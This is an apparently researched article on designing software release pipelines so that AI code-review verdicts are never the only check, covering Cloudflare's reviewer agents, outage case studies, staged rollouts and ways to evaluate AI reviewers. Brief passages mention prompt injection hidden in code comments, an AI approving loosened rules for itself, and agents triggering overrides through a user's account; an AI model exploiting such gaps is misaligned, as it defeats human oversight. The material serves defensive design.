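Products already have two safeguards for approval rules. Google Cloud's *Manage pull request approvals with CODEOWNERS* describes a system that reads the rules only from the branch the change would merge into, so a pull request can't rewrite the rules for its own approval. CodeAnt, which sells an AI approver, sends any pull request that edits its policy to a person. A team needs both safeguards. With only the first, an AI could approve a pull request that loosens the rules, and the next pull request would be judged under the looser rules. The same protection should cover the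 approved list of files in a package, the reviewer's instructions and the settings for automatic merging.

Teams would be safer not letting an AI alone choose the tier. If a classifier mistakes a migration for a routine change, nobody reads it, and the team may not learn of the error until something breaks. A fixed rule can send every change in the migrations folder to two people. The classifier can then sort the rest, and be allowed to add approvals but not to remove any that the rule requires.

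For configuration changes, size is a poor substitute for these questions. Cloudflare's outage came from a missing part of one command, and deleting a single digit can turn a £40 threshold into £4. Yet cubic, another vendor, lists "small config edits" among the low-risk changes its product can approve. A person can read and approve a small diff faster, but its size is little guide to the harm it could do. A team could let an AI approve the colour of a banner and still require a person for prices, passwords and access permissions.

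The AI may not see all of a large change, so CodeAnt sends a change to a person if it touches more than 300 files, if its text exceeds 60,000 characters, or if part of the diff is missing. It also withholds approval if the model fails to run. If it approved changes by default in these cases, they could go live when the AI had read only part of them or none.

Who wrote the change also matters. Monperrus concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in comments or other text in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence. An open-source project that accepts changes from strangers therefore has good reason to require human approval even for documentation changes, which have plenty of room for hidden instructions.

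## How should a release pipeline be built so that no AI verdict is the only check?

An AI reviewer can pass a faulty change, block a good one or give no verdict, and a release pipeline has to handle each failure. A different kind of check must be able to stop a fault that the AI passed, or at least limit the harm. A person must be able to overrule a wrong block. The team should decide in advance whether changes wait or go ahead when the AI is down.

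The potential harm determines how early the non-AI check has to come. If a change breaks the online shop's checkout, releasing it to a few customers first may be enough protection. If a package contains a private file, a non-AI check, such as a list of approved files, has to block the package before release.

### The layers in order

A change meets the layers below in roughly this order, although monitoring starts as soon as the first users have the new version.

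| Layer | What it receives | What it can stop | If it is wrong | If it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule checks | Code, configuration and the finished package | A merge or a release | The same fault gets through every time, or good changes wait until someone corrects the rule | Hold the change |
| AI review | The diff, the surrounding code and any record of what the author intended | A merge, if the finding is serious | Later layers have to catch the fault, or a person has to lift the block | Try another model, then ask a person |
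| Routing by risk | The list of changed files and the AI's assessment | Nothing directly, but it determines who must approve | Nobody reads a risky change | Treat every change as high-risk |
| Human approval | The change and a specific question about it | A merge or a release | The fault reaches the first users | Wait, or ask a named deputy |
| Staged rollout | The approved package or configuration | The spread of a fault beyond the first users | The first stage looks healthy and the fault spreads | Don't release |
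| Automatic rollback | An alarm and the previous version | Harm that is still going on | It removes a good change, or restores a version with the same fault | A person rolls back by hand |
| Monitoring | Measurements from the live system | Nothing directly, but it triggers the rollback | The harm continues unnoticed | Stop widening every rollout |

If a check breaks before a release, the safe response is usually to wait. After a release, waiting prolongs any harm the release is causing, so engineers need to know how to roll back without the automatic system.

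Fixed-rule checks come first because they take seconds and there is little point in paying for an AI review of code that doesn't compile. They have to run again on the finished package after the merge. An AI should also do a second review then, when it can read the list of packaged files and the configuration that will actually run.

Configuration changes need to go through the same layers as code. Cloudflare suffered two large outages in late 2025 after configuration changes reached hundreds of its data centres almost at once. According to InfoQ (2026), one disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the other affected roughly 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company already released software in stages with automatic rollback, but doing the same for configuration took each team a lot of work. In May 2026, Cloudflare described Snapstone,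 a new tool that packages each configuration change and releases it gradually by default.

### Cloudflare's AI reviewers

Cloudflare also built an AI review system, which it describes in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). When an engineer opens a pull request, a fixed rule determines how many AI agents review it. A change of up to 10 lines gets one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets a few. Larger changes get up to seven specialists, as does any change to files whose names suggest they concern security.

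The specialist agents cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's engineering rules, and whether the project's written instructions for AI agents are still accurate. Each has a list of problems to report and a list of things to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, ignores theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the list of things to ignore more valuable, because without it the agents produced far too many speculative warnings.

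Another agent, the coordinator, merges the reports. It removes duplicates, judges how severe each problem is and drops findings that seem speculative or wrong, reading the source code if it is unsure. It then follows these rules.

| Findings that remain | Coordinator's action |
|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to the live system | Approves with comments |
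| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraws any earlier approval |
| Anything critical, or a risk to the live system | Blocks the merge |

A critical finding is a problem that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. The rules are deliberately weighted towards approval, so a single warning doesn't hold up an otherwise clean change. This reduces false alarms but makes the other layers more important. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review. For instance, an agent can flag that a change alters how other programs must communicate with a service, but it can't confirm that all those programs have been updated.

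The system is better at catching bugs in code than errors in packaging or release. Before the agents see a diff, a filter removes source maps, compressed code and the files that record the exact versions of outside libraries. This saves money and reduces distraction, but an engineer who accidentally added a source map to the shared code could easily get approval. The release reviewer, which uses one of the cheaper models, runs only when the diff includes release-related files. It produced about half a percent of all findings.

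Cloudflare also asks AI to enforce some rules that a simple program could check. One rule bans the command `.unwrap()` in most Rust code, because it crashes the program if a value is missing or invalid. A Rust program that used it was involved in one of the 2025 outages. Cloudflare argues that enforcing its rules earlier would have prevented both outages, because the pull requests would have been rejected. That is plausible for this rule, but a text search could find the command every time, even when no model was available.

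### The first month

Cloudflare (2026) reports that the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in the 30 days from 10 March 2026. Half of the reviews finished within 3 minutes 39 seconds, and 99% within about ten minutes. The average review cost $1.19. Engineers often revised a change and had it reviewed again, so the average cost per pull request was about $3.25.

Engineers can overrule the system by commenting "break glass". They did so 288 times, or for 0.6% of pull requests, which is the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. It suggests that the AI rarely obstructed engineers enough for them to overrule it, which would make them more likely to tolerate a blocking check.

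The figure is weaker evidence of how often the blocks were right, because most pull requests probably weren't blocked. The share of blocked pull requests that engineers forced through would be more useful, but Cloudflare doesn't give it. If the AI blocked 5% of pull requests, engineers overrode about 12% of the blocks. If it blocked only 1%, they overrode about 60%. Some overrides may also have been for urgent fixes that the AI would have approved.

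Engineers can also bypass the AI less visibly by replying "won't fix" to a finding, which the system then treats as resolved. Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings. A team that copies this design should count those replies along with the overrides, and should probably require a second person to dismiss anything critical.

### When the AI gives no verdict

Cloudflare's system makes several attempts to get a verdict. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. It stops any reviewer that produces no output for a minute, limits most reviewers to five minutes each, and ends the whole set after 25 minutes. If an AI company has an outage, an engineer can change a central setting to make reviews already running stop using that company's models within five seconds.

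These measures keep reviews running, but they can hide a weaker review. An approval from a fallback model looks the same as any other, although the older model may miss bugs that the usual one would catch. A review can also finish without one of its specialists, since the five-minute limit is meant to stop a slow reviewer from delaying the rest. The pipeline should therefore record which models and reviewers contributed to each verdict. If the security reviewer timed out on a change to the login page, the team should treat the review as incomplete.

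If every model fails, the pipeline can let changes through (fail open) or hold them (fail closed). Cloudflare's pull requests averaged 67 an hour, so failing closed for two hours would hold up about 134. If 2% of those contained a serious fault and the AI would have caught 72% of the faulty ones, failing open would let about two more faulty changes past the AI check.

If the AI only advises a person who has to approve the change anyway, the pipeline can fail open, and that person can review the change more carefully. If the AI's approval replaces a person's, failing open means that nobody reviews the change, so the pipeline should hold it until a person reviews it. The following function applies this rule to a merge.

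```python
def may_merge(tests_pass, ai, approvals, needed, override):
    if not tests_pass:
        return False
    if override:
        return True
    if ai == "block":
        return False
    if ai == "no verdict":
        needed = max(needed, 1)
    return approvals >= needed
```

Here `approvals` counts the people who have approved the change, and `needed` is the number its risk tier requires. A correction to a help page needs no human approval if the AI passes it, but needs one if the AI gives no verdict. A diff too long for the model to read should count as "no verdict". Otherwise the largest changes would get through without a review.

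Cloudflare has a third option, which it calls failing stale, for its live network. If a server can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. This wouldn't work for review, because the AI's last good verdict was about different code.

### A recorded override

An emergency fix may be too urgent to wait for AI review, and the emergency itself may be why the AI isn't working. Cloudflare's AI reviewers get their settings from Cloudflare's own platform, so an outage there could disable them just when engineers need to merge a repair. The company had a similar problem with other tools. Its staff log in through its own security products, and only a handful of people could use the emergency routes around them. Cloudflare has since created backup routes for 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them.

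If a pipeline has no official override, engineers under pressure will find an unofficial one, such as releasing from a laptop, and the team may never learn which checks they skipped. The pipeline should therefore include an override and record who used it, why, and which checks it bypassed. It can then open a task for someone to review the change the next day. Cloudflare's system checks for an override before the AI review begins, so the override works even if every model is down. The system also logs each use.

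An override should skip as little as possible. Emergency repairs are risky because people make them in a hurry and AI reviewers tend to do worse on bug fixes. In the function above, an override skips the AI and human approvals but not the tests. Fixed-rule checks on the package take seconds, so there is rarely a good reason to skip them either. The fix should still go through a staged rollout, though a faster one.

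### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

The harm from a fault is roughly the share of users exposed, times how long they are exposed, times how badly it affects them. The shorter of Cloudflare's two outages hit 28% of applications for 25 minutes. If those applications were completely down, the harm was equivalent to the whole network failing for seven minutes. If the change had gone to 1% of the network first, and the engineers had taken just as long to remove it, the harm would have been equivalent to the whole network failing for about four seconds.

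That comparison overstates the benefit of the small stage, because a fault that affects fewer users also takes longer to notice. Suppose 100 customers a minute try to pay at the online shop, and a faulty change makes 20% of payments fail. The shop's monitoring needs ten extra failures before it can tell the fault from ordinary declined cards. After a full release, 20 payments fail every minute, and the alarm sounds after 30 seconds. In a 1% stage, one payment fails every five minutes on average, and the alarm sounds after 50 minutes.

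Ten payments fail before the alarm in both cases. The small stage reduces only the failures that happen between the alarm and the end of the rollback. The total number of failed payments is

*k* + *s* × *n* × *e* × *t*

where *k* is the number of failures that triggers the alarm, *s* the share of customers with the new version, *n* the number of payments attempted per minute, *e* the share of those that the fault breaks, and *t* the minutes from alarm to rollback.

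| | A person rolls back in 30 minutes | Automatic rollback in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 610 failed payments | 30 |
| 1% first stage | 16 | 10 |

The small first stage cuts the harm by a factor of 38 if a person has to respond, but only by a factor of three if rollback is automatic. Adding automatic rollback to a full release therefore helps almost as much as adding a small first stage. A team should still have both, because either can fail.

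Detecting rarer faults requires a longer or larger first stage. A 1% stage lasting 30 minutes covers about 30 payments. If a fault breaks one payment in a hundred, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that it breaks none of them and the stage looks healthy. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the stage has to cover about 300 payments, which takes five hours at 1% or half an hour at 10%. A fault that causes no failed payments, such as the one in the delivery threshold, won't trigger this alarm however large the stage is.

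An urgent fix can't spend hours at 1%, but it could start at 10%. The fault that breaks 20% of payments would then set off the alarm in five minutes, and with automatic rollback about 12 payments would fail. That is hardly worse than the 1% stage and takes a tenth of the time.

Which users get a release first matters as well as how many. Cloudflare releases changes to one of its main systems to free customers first, and more slowly to its most critical customers. An early fault then does less harm, but free customers may use the product differently, so a successful first stage is weaker evidence that the release is safe for paying customers.

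### Microsoft's July fix

In November 2026, a fault that had passed through a staged rollout months earlier caused one of Microsoft's worst outages. The Exchange Online email service and the products that depend on it failed worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals, and cites an outside estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

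Microsoft published its own report, MO1550821, in the Admin Center, a portal for customers' administrators, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes the preliminary version at length. The fault was in a fix for the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's services. Microsoft rolled out the fix in stages over several weeks from July and saw no problems, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months. But under certain loads, processes on a server competed for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding.

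Microsoft's load tests missed the fault partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer processor cores, while the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the products, gave this explanation in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Testing on weak hardware is a sensible way to check whether a program is too slow, but it can miss a fault that appears only when many cores compete.

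On 12 November, a network problem caused traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, to move automatically to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* says the final report described it as routine, because Microsoft was deploying a new version of the service. If so, the rollout of one change helped expose a fault in another.

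With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others had to carry about 16% more traffic. When North American demand peaked, some of them failed, and automatic systems sent their traffic to the rest. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If the remaining fifth had to carry all the traffic, each server would have five times its normal load.

In the formula above, *e* was zero at the servers' July loads, so making the first stage smaller or longer would probably not have revealed the fault. A better test would have used the newest hardware and given the first servers more than their normal share of traffic. An AI reviewer might have questioned the lock, but Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly miss faults that depend on timing.

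Rollback didn't help either, because after three months the recent versions all contained the fault. Day's *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* reports that removing recent updates had no effect. Lamanna said the company's usual methods of reversing a change, including its feature flags, didn't help either, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the old code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and put it back, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Waiting traffic overwhelmed many of the servers that returned to service before the repair.

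Rollback works much better when the fault is recent. In March 2025, Microsoft ended an outage of Outlook and other services after about three and a half hours by reversing a code change, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Outage* reports.

Barriers between groups of servers could have limited the November outage even though nobody had found the fault. Microsoft had such barriers, but they failed to contain the outage. In its final report, Microsoft concluded that its "regional failure zones are too large", according to Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage*. It plans to give different services separate gateway capacity and improve its tests by March 2027, Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma* reports. A pipeline can't catch every fault, so the live system has to stop failures in some servers from spreading to the rest.

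Microsoft also now aims to deploy urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour, after an urgent fix in a separate incident took five or six days to reach every server. The July fault did not show up during several weeks of rollout, so a one-hour rollout would not reveal a similar one. Barriers and load tests therefore matter more as releases get faster, because the rollout will provide less evidence.

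### When the safeguards fail

After an outage of its Azure cloud service in 2014, Microsoft promised that its tools would enforce applying changes in small batches, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2014). Automatic enforcement stops a hurried engineer from skipping the stages of a rollout, but a bug in the tool can still cause stages to be skipped.

In September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's rollout system left many customers unable to log in, as ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes. Microsoft normally sent changes to its login service first to a test group without customer data, then to four more groups over several days. The defect sent one update to all the groups at once. Engineers knew of the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because the same system's records were corrupted, so they had to bypass the system and restore the service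 by hand. In October 2025, a software bug disabled the checks that should have stopped a faulty Azure configuration change, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*.

Microsoft's 2020 outage shows why rollout and rollback shouldn't depend on the same records. A separate program could count the servers running the new version and raise an alarm if the number is above the limit for the current stage. Engineers also need a copy of the previous version that the rollout tool can't alter, and some practice in restoring it. Microsoft responded to the outage partly by holding more rollback drills.

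### Separation of powers

An AI that reviews a change shouldn't also be able to release it, edit the policy that governs its verdict or use the override. If it can, a single bad judgement can defeat several checks at once. Text inside a change can mislead an AI reviewer, so a team should limit the damage the reviewer could do even if its judgement failed completely. The online shop could divide the powers as follows.

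| Power | Who or what holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the change, the package and the configuration | AI reviewer | Read-only access and no credentials for the live system |
| Decide whether the change can merge | A small fixed program | Reads the policy from the main version of the code, never from the change under review |
| Edit the policy | Two people together | The AI may comment on an edit but not approve it |
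| Release the package | A separate program | Accepts only the exact package that passed the checks |
| Use the override | Named engineers | Each use leaves a record |

The AI reviewer needs one credential to post its verdict. That credential should let it comment on pull requests, and perhaps approve or block them, but not merge them or change settings. The team should also check the reviewer's machine for stray credentials like the one that let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

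A reviewer that runs code needs more safeguards than one that only reads it, because it executes a change that nobody has approved yet. The team can run the reviewer on a machine that has no credentials and can't reach the live system, then delete the machine afterward. The reviewer can still test most changes there, although it won't see the real data or traffic.

Cloudflare's design separates some of these powers. A central service outside the code under review sets which models are used, so an engineer can't switch to a weaker reviewer by editing a pull request. But each team can store review instructions in a file alongside its code. As with the approval policy, the reviewers should read that file only from the main version of the code.

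Cloudflare requires a human reviewer to write the "break glass" comment that triggers the override, but coding agents often work through their user's account, so an agent's comment may look like the person's. A pipeline can prevent this by requiring whoever uses the override to touch a physical security key, which an agent can't do.

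## How can a team tell whether its AI check works?

In April 2026, Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on a bug that had already reached users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug came from a change on 26 March meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after a break. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits. The change should have cleared the old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and Claude carried on with less and less record of what it was doing. Users complained that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself.

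The bug passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) reports that staff were also using different builds from the public. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

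Anthropic then ran its Code Review tool on the pull requests that caused the bug, and gave it the other repositories needed to understand them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

### What one test can show

The result shows that an AI reviewer can find a bug that many other checks missed. It is much weaker evidence that Opus 4.7 is the better reviewer, because a model may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. If each model had a 50% chance of finding this bug, a single run of each would produce Anthropic's result a quarter of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it did, or whether Opus 4.7 could find the bug without the extra repositories. Running both models with and without those repositories would have separated the effect of the model from that of the context.

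Anthropic also knew which pull requests to test and which repositories mattered, because its engineers had already found the cause. In March, someone would have had to guess that the fault lay in the interaction between Claude Code, Anthropic's programming interface and the feature that stores reasoning. The AI reviewer would also have been reading every other change that month, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms it would have raised. Opus 4.7 wasn't released until 16 April, three weeks after the bug.

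Anthropic is now adding support for extra repositories to Code Review, a sensible response even to a single case. But a team needs many more cases to know how much to rely on its reviewer.

### Replaying past incidents

The team can start by collecting its past incidents, including those from packaging, configuration and release, and tracing each to the change that caused it. CRBugBench had to infer the cause from later repairs, but a company can usually find it in its incident report. Some incidents have no change to review, such as Cloudflare's command that didn't specify an environment. The team should still test the AI on these, giving it whatever it would have received at the time and counting a miss if it would have received nothing. Leaving them out would make the AI look better at preventing deployment errors than it is.

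The next step is to restore everything to its state just before the release and hide what people learned afterwards. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a copy of the repository with all later history deleted. A company also needs to hide the incident report, any new tests, and any warnings that engineers have since added to the AI's instructions. A line such as "check what happens after an idle session" would reveal Anthropic's bug. A model trained after a public incident may also have read about it, so famous outages make poor test cases for new models. Nobody should tell the AI that the change is faulty.

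Before the AI runs, someone should write down the cause of each incident in a sentence or two. Otherwise, a vague remark such as "consider idle sessions" can look like a catch to someone who already knows the answer. Scorers shouldn't know which model wrote each review, and they should require the right diagnosis, not just the right file. In CRBugBench, reviews often named the right file but gave the wrong diagnosis, and a lenient scorer could easily have counted many of them as catches.

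The test also needs sound changes, which CRBugBench lacks. Without them, an AI that objected to everything could get a perfect score. The team can pick changes that have run for six months without needing a repair, and match them to the faulty ones by size and date. If the sound changes were all tiny, an AI could do well just by flagging anything long. Some of the supposedly sound changes may contain faults nobody has noticed, so a person should look at each flag before calling it a false alarm.

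### How much 25 incidents can show

Suppose the AI catches 20 of 25 past incidents. Its recall in the test is 80%, but another 25 incidents from the same company might have given 70% or 90%. A confidence interval gives a range of values for the true recall that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples and is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

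where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of incidents and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 25, this comes to (0.877 ± 0.175) / 1.154, or 61% to 91%.

| Incidents caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7, if Anthropic ran the model once. For that row, the simplest textbook formula would give an absurd interval of 100% to 100%. Yang and colleagues used Wilson's formula for their quality check, in which 37 of 40 bugs were valid, and got an interval of 80% to 97%.

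These intervals account only for chance. If ten of the 25 incidents came from the same badly designed tool, the test contains less information than the formula assumes. Running every review four times is worth doing because it gives a steadier average, but the team still has only 25 incidents, not 100.

A set of 25 incidents is even less useful for comparing two good models. Suppose the old model caught 20 and a new one catches all 25, so they differ on five. If the models were equally good, each difference would be a coin toss, and one model or the other would catch all five about 6% of the time. So even a perfect score would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The team might reasonably switch anyway, since the new model did at least as well on every incident, but the improvement isn't proven.

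False alarms are easier to measure because there are many sound changes to test on. If the AI flags 20 of 200 sound changes, the false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 15%. In the test, 20 of the 40 flags were right, but only because one change in nine was faulty. If only 2% of a team's changes contained a serious fault, and the AI had 80% recall, between 10% and 20% of flags would be right. The team should use its real share of faulty changes to estimate how many flags will be right.

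### What past incidents leave out

Replaying past incidents tests the AI only on faults that got past every check the team had at the time. It can't show whether the AI would also have caught the faults that a test or a colleague stopped.

How much this matters depends on what the team plans to do. Suppose its changes contain 100 serious faults a year, of which human reviewers catch 50 and the other 50 become incidents. The AI would catch 40 of the faults that reviewers catch and 32 of those they miss, which is close to Opus 5's results on the two halves of CRBugBench.

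| Who reviews the changes | Faults that become incidents |
|---|---|
| People only | 50 |
| AI only | 28 |
| People and AI | 18 |

The replay gives a recall of 64% (32 of 50), which correctly predicts that adding the AI would cut incidents from 50 to 18. But if the team then drops human review, incidents rise to 28, because the AI misses ten faults that people used to catch. The replay didn't include those ten, so to find them the team has to add faults that reviewers, tests and staged rollouts have stopped. Review comments and failed builds are a good source, though teams rarely record them as carefully as outages.

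Past incidents are also a misleading test if the AI reviewer was already running when they happened, because they include only faults that it missed or that people let through despite its warning. An AI that had stopped 95 faults out of 100 might score close to zero on the remaining five, so a team that tested it only on those could end up replacing an excellent reviewer.

### Observe-only trials

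In an observe-only trial, the AI reviews every live change and the pipeline records its verdict, but the verdict has no effect and the human reviewers don't see it. Claude Ship has a mode like this for approvals. The main advantage over a replay is that the AI works with the current mix of changes and the material it would receive in actual use. The team also learns how often reviews time out and what they cost.

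A trial can measure an AI check's false-alarm rate much faster than its recall, the share of real faults it catches. A team that merges 500 changes a month can estimate the false-alarm rate within weeks. Estimating recall takes longer because it requires a sample of serious faults, and some take months to appear. If 2% of the changes contain a serious fault, the team merges ten a month, but at 0.2% it would need over two years to collect 25.

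A team that checks only the changes the AI flagged will never find the faults it missed. Reading a sample of the changes the AI passed can reveal those faults, but it is inefficient. In the earlier example, the AI passed 888 changes, of which about six were faulty. A person who read 100 of the 888 at random would have only about a 50% chance of finding any of the six.

Keeping the verdicts hidden matters because a developer who sees a correct warning may fix the fault before it causes an incident, and the warning may later look like a false alarm. But a team can't let a dangerous change reach customers just to complete its data, so one person outside the normal review could read the most serious findings, stop a release when the AI is right, and record the case as a catch.

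A trial that hides the AI's verdicts from reviewers can't measure automation bias. To measure it, the team could show reviewers the AI's comments on a random half of the changes and compare how many faults get through in each half. This is the fairest test of whether the AI helps, but it needs thousands of changes because faults that get through are rare.

### Planted faults

A team that has had few packaging or release incidents can test its checks by putting a known fault into a practice release and seeing which check stops it. Tufano and colleagues planted problems to study reviewers, and the same method works for the later steps of deployment.

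| Planted fault | How to plant it | What the AI needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| A source map in the package | Add the file after the build | The list of files in the finished package |
| Free delivery for "more than £40" | Change the wording before creating the diff | The shop's rule for an order of exactly £40 |
| Old code on one of eight servers | Skip one practice server | The version running on each server |
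| A command with no environment named | Leave the name out on a practice system | The command and the written procedure |

These tests can cover the people as well as the AI. If the AI reports the source map and a release manager approves the package anyway, the team learns that the AI caught the error but its report didn't stop the release.

Planted faults can be too easy to catch, because people tend to plant mistakes that are simple to describe, and an odd edit stands out in an otherwise tidy change. Deleting a safety check from existing code also leaves the removed lines visible in the diff, which doesn't happen when a developer forgets to write the check. To simulate that omission, the tester has to remove the check from the new code before creating the diff. A high score on planted faults is therefore weaker evidence than a high score on real ones. A low score is more informative, since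 an AI that misses an obvious source map will probably miss subtler problems too.

The exercise can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so the planted file should contain invented data and no real passwords. A fixed rule should block the release of any package on the tester's list, in case every other check fails.

### Why reverts and incidents can mislead

Once the AI is in use, a team can judge it by comparing its verdicts with what happened later. If the team reverted a change the AI had approved, the AI seems to have missed something.

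Anthropic's April report shows how unreliable a count of reverts can be. It describes two changes, besides the caching bug, that made Claude Code worse. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long delays, and it reverted this on 7 April because users preferred better answers. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's replies, and it reverted that four days later. According to Anthropic, engineers fixed the caching bug rather than reverting the change that caused it. A count of reverts would include a product decision and an instruction whose effect nobody could have seen in the diff, but leave out the one ordinary coding error.

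The revert rate can also fall because a team starts repairing faulty changes with new ones instead of reverting them. Suppose a team releases 1,000 changes in a quarter and 50 are faulty. It reverts 40 and repairs ten, so its revert rate is 4%. A year later, it again releases 1,000 changes with 50 faulty, but AI has made repairs so quick to write that it reverts only 20 and repairs 30. The revert rate has halved, but users have met as many faults as before. The same could happen if a manager set a target for fewer reverts.

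DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google Cloud, uses two measures that avoid this problem. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, whether a rollback or a quick repair. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and caused by an incident. Neither rate would have improved in the example.

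Any measure can mislead once people have a reason to improve the number. In June 2026, DORA warned companies against treating AI spending as a sign of performance, after some had begun ranking employees by how much AI they used. A target for how many AI findings developers accept would create the same problem, because the easiest way to meet it is to accept trivial findings.

Incident counts are harder to manipulate but vary a lot by chance. If a team has 12 incidents in the quarter before it introduces an AI reviewer and eight in the quarter after, the drop is weak evidence that the reviewer helped. A difference at least that large would occur about half the time even if the underlying incident rate stayed the same. The count can also change because the number of releases changed, or rise because better monitoring revealed incidents that nobody would have noticed before.

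### What DORA's survey can support

DORA's 2025 report also contains the best-known evidence on AI and release stability. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. People who had adopted AI more fully reported that their teams delivered more changes but had less stable releases. The 2024 survey had linked AI to both lower output and lower stability, so only the output result improved.

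DORA found no sign that instability did less damage where people used more AI. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing an argument some people make, that instability matters less when AI lets a team repair faults quickly.

The survey is evidence that AI use and unstable releases tend to occur together, but much weaker evidence that one causes the other. A team under heavy pressure might both use more AI and break more things. DORA compared people with similar traits and working conditions, but this adjustment removes the effect of pressure only if the survey measured pressure well. Each person also answered only once, so the data can't show whether AI use came before the instability. The same people reported both, and nobody checked their answers against release records.

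DORA didn't measure AI review. Its adoption score combines how much people relied on AI, how often they used it and how much they trusted its output. A developer who uses AI to write code and never to check it could score very high. Because trust is part of the score, the survey can't separate heavy use from excessive trust, which seems a likelier cause of bad releases. The survey is also out of date on agents, since 61% of respondents had never used AI that works largely unsupervised.

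*Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey, 2026) draws on a qualitative analysis of enterprise software engineers and suggests one explanation for DORA's results: the time AI saves in writing code often goes into checking it. That would fit with overloaded reviewers letting more faults through, but it doesn't show that they did.

A newer figure, the $344,000 downtime cost reported by InfoQ (2026), needs even more caution. It comes from the sample calculator in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) and depends on the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. That rise is an assumption, not a measurement, and users can replace it with their own numbers. The report sensibly advises companies to record a baseline before adopting AI and then watch the failure rate.

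The baseline is worth having, but a small team is unlikely to get a quick answer from it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, the team would need about 8,100 deployments before the change and as many after. At 200 deployments a month, each period would take more than three years. Replays and planted faults give an answer much sooner.

### Testing again when something changes

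A test result applies only to the model, instructions, tools and code that were tested. In CRBugBench, newer models sometimes missed bugs that the older ones had caught, up to 8.9%, though Yang and colleagues don't say what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of all 1,000 open-source tasks, the newer model missed 89 such bugs in the worst case. A team that relied on the AI to catch one of those kinds of bug would be worse off after the upgrade, even though the average result improved.

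Some of those losses may be due to chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of catching each of 200 difficult bugs in a set of 1,000. If it reviews the whole set twice, it will catch about 50 of them only the first time and another 50 only the second. The 50 it missed the second time will look like a 5% loss, even though the model hasn't changed. The team should run the old model again alongside the new one, several times each, and look for incidents that the old model catches reliably and the new one doesn't.

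Instructions also need retesting when the model changes, because an instruction that helps one model may not help the next. Telling the reviewer to be comprehensive raised recall for most models in CRBugBench. With Opus 5, it increased the average number of findings on the post-merge bugs from 6.8 to 10.8, but recall within the first five findings fell from 64.2% to 62.4%. Changing the model can also change the cost of a review. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5 started an average of nine sub-agents per review, while Opus 4.8 hardly ever started any.

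An AI reviewer can also change without anyone on the team touching it. A team that built its reviewer on Claude Code and kept the default reasoning effort could have received weaker reviews for a month after Anthropic lowered that default. The length limit on replies might have mattered more, since it asked for final answers of at most 100 words unless the task needed more, and Opus 5's reviews in CRBugBench averaged over 1,000. Teams can avoid some of these changes by specifying the model version and effort level in the pipeline's settings.

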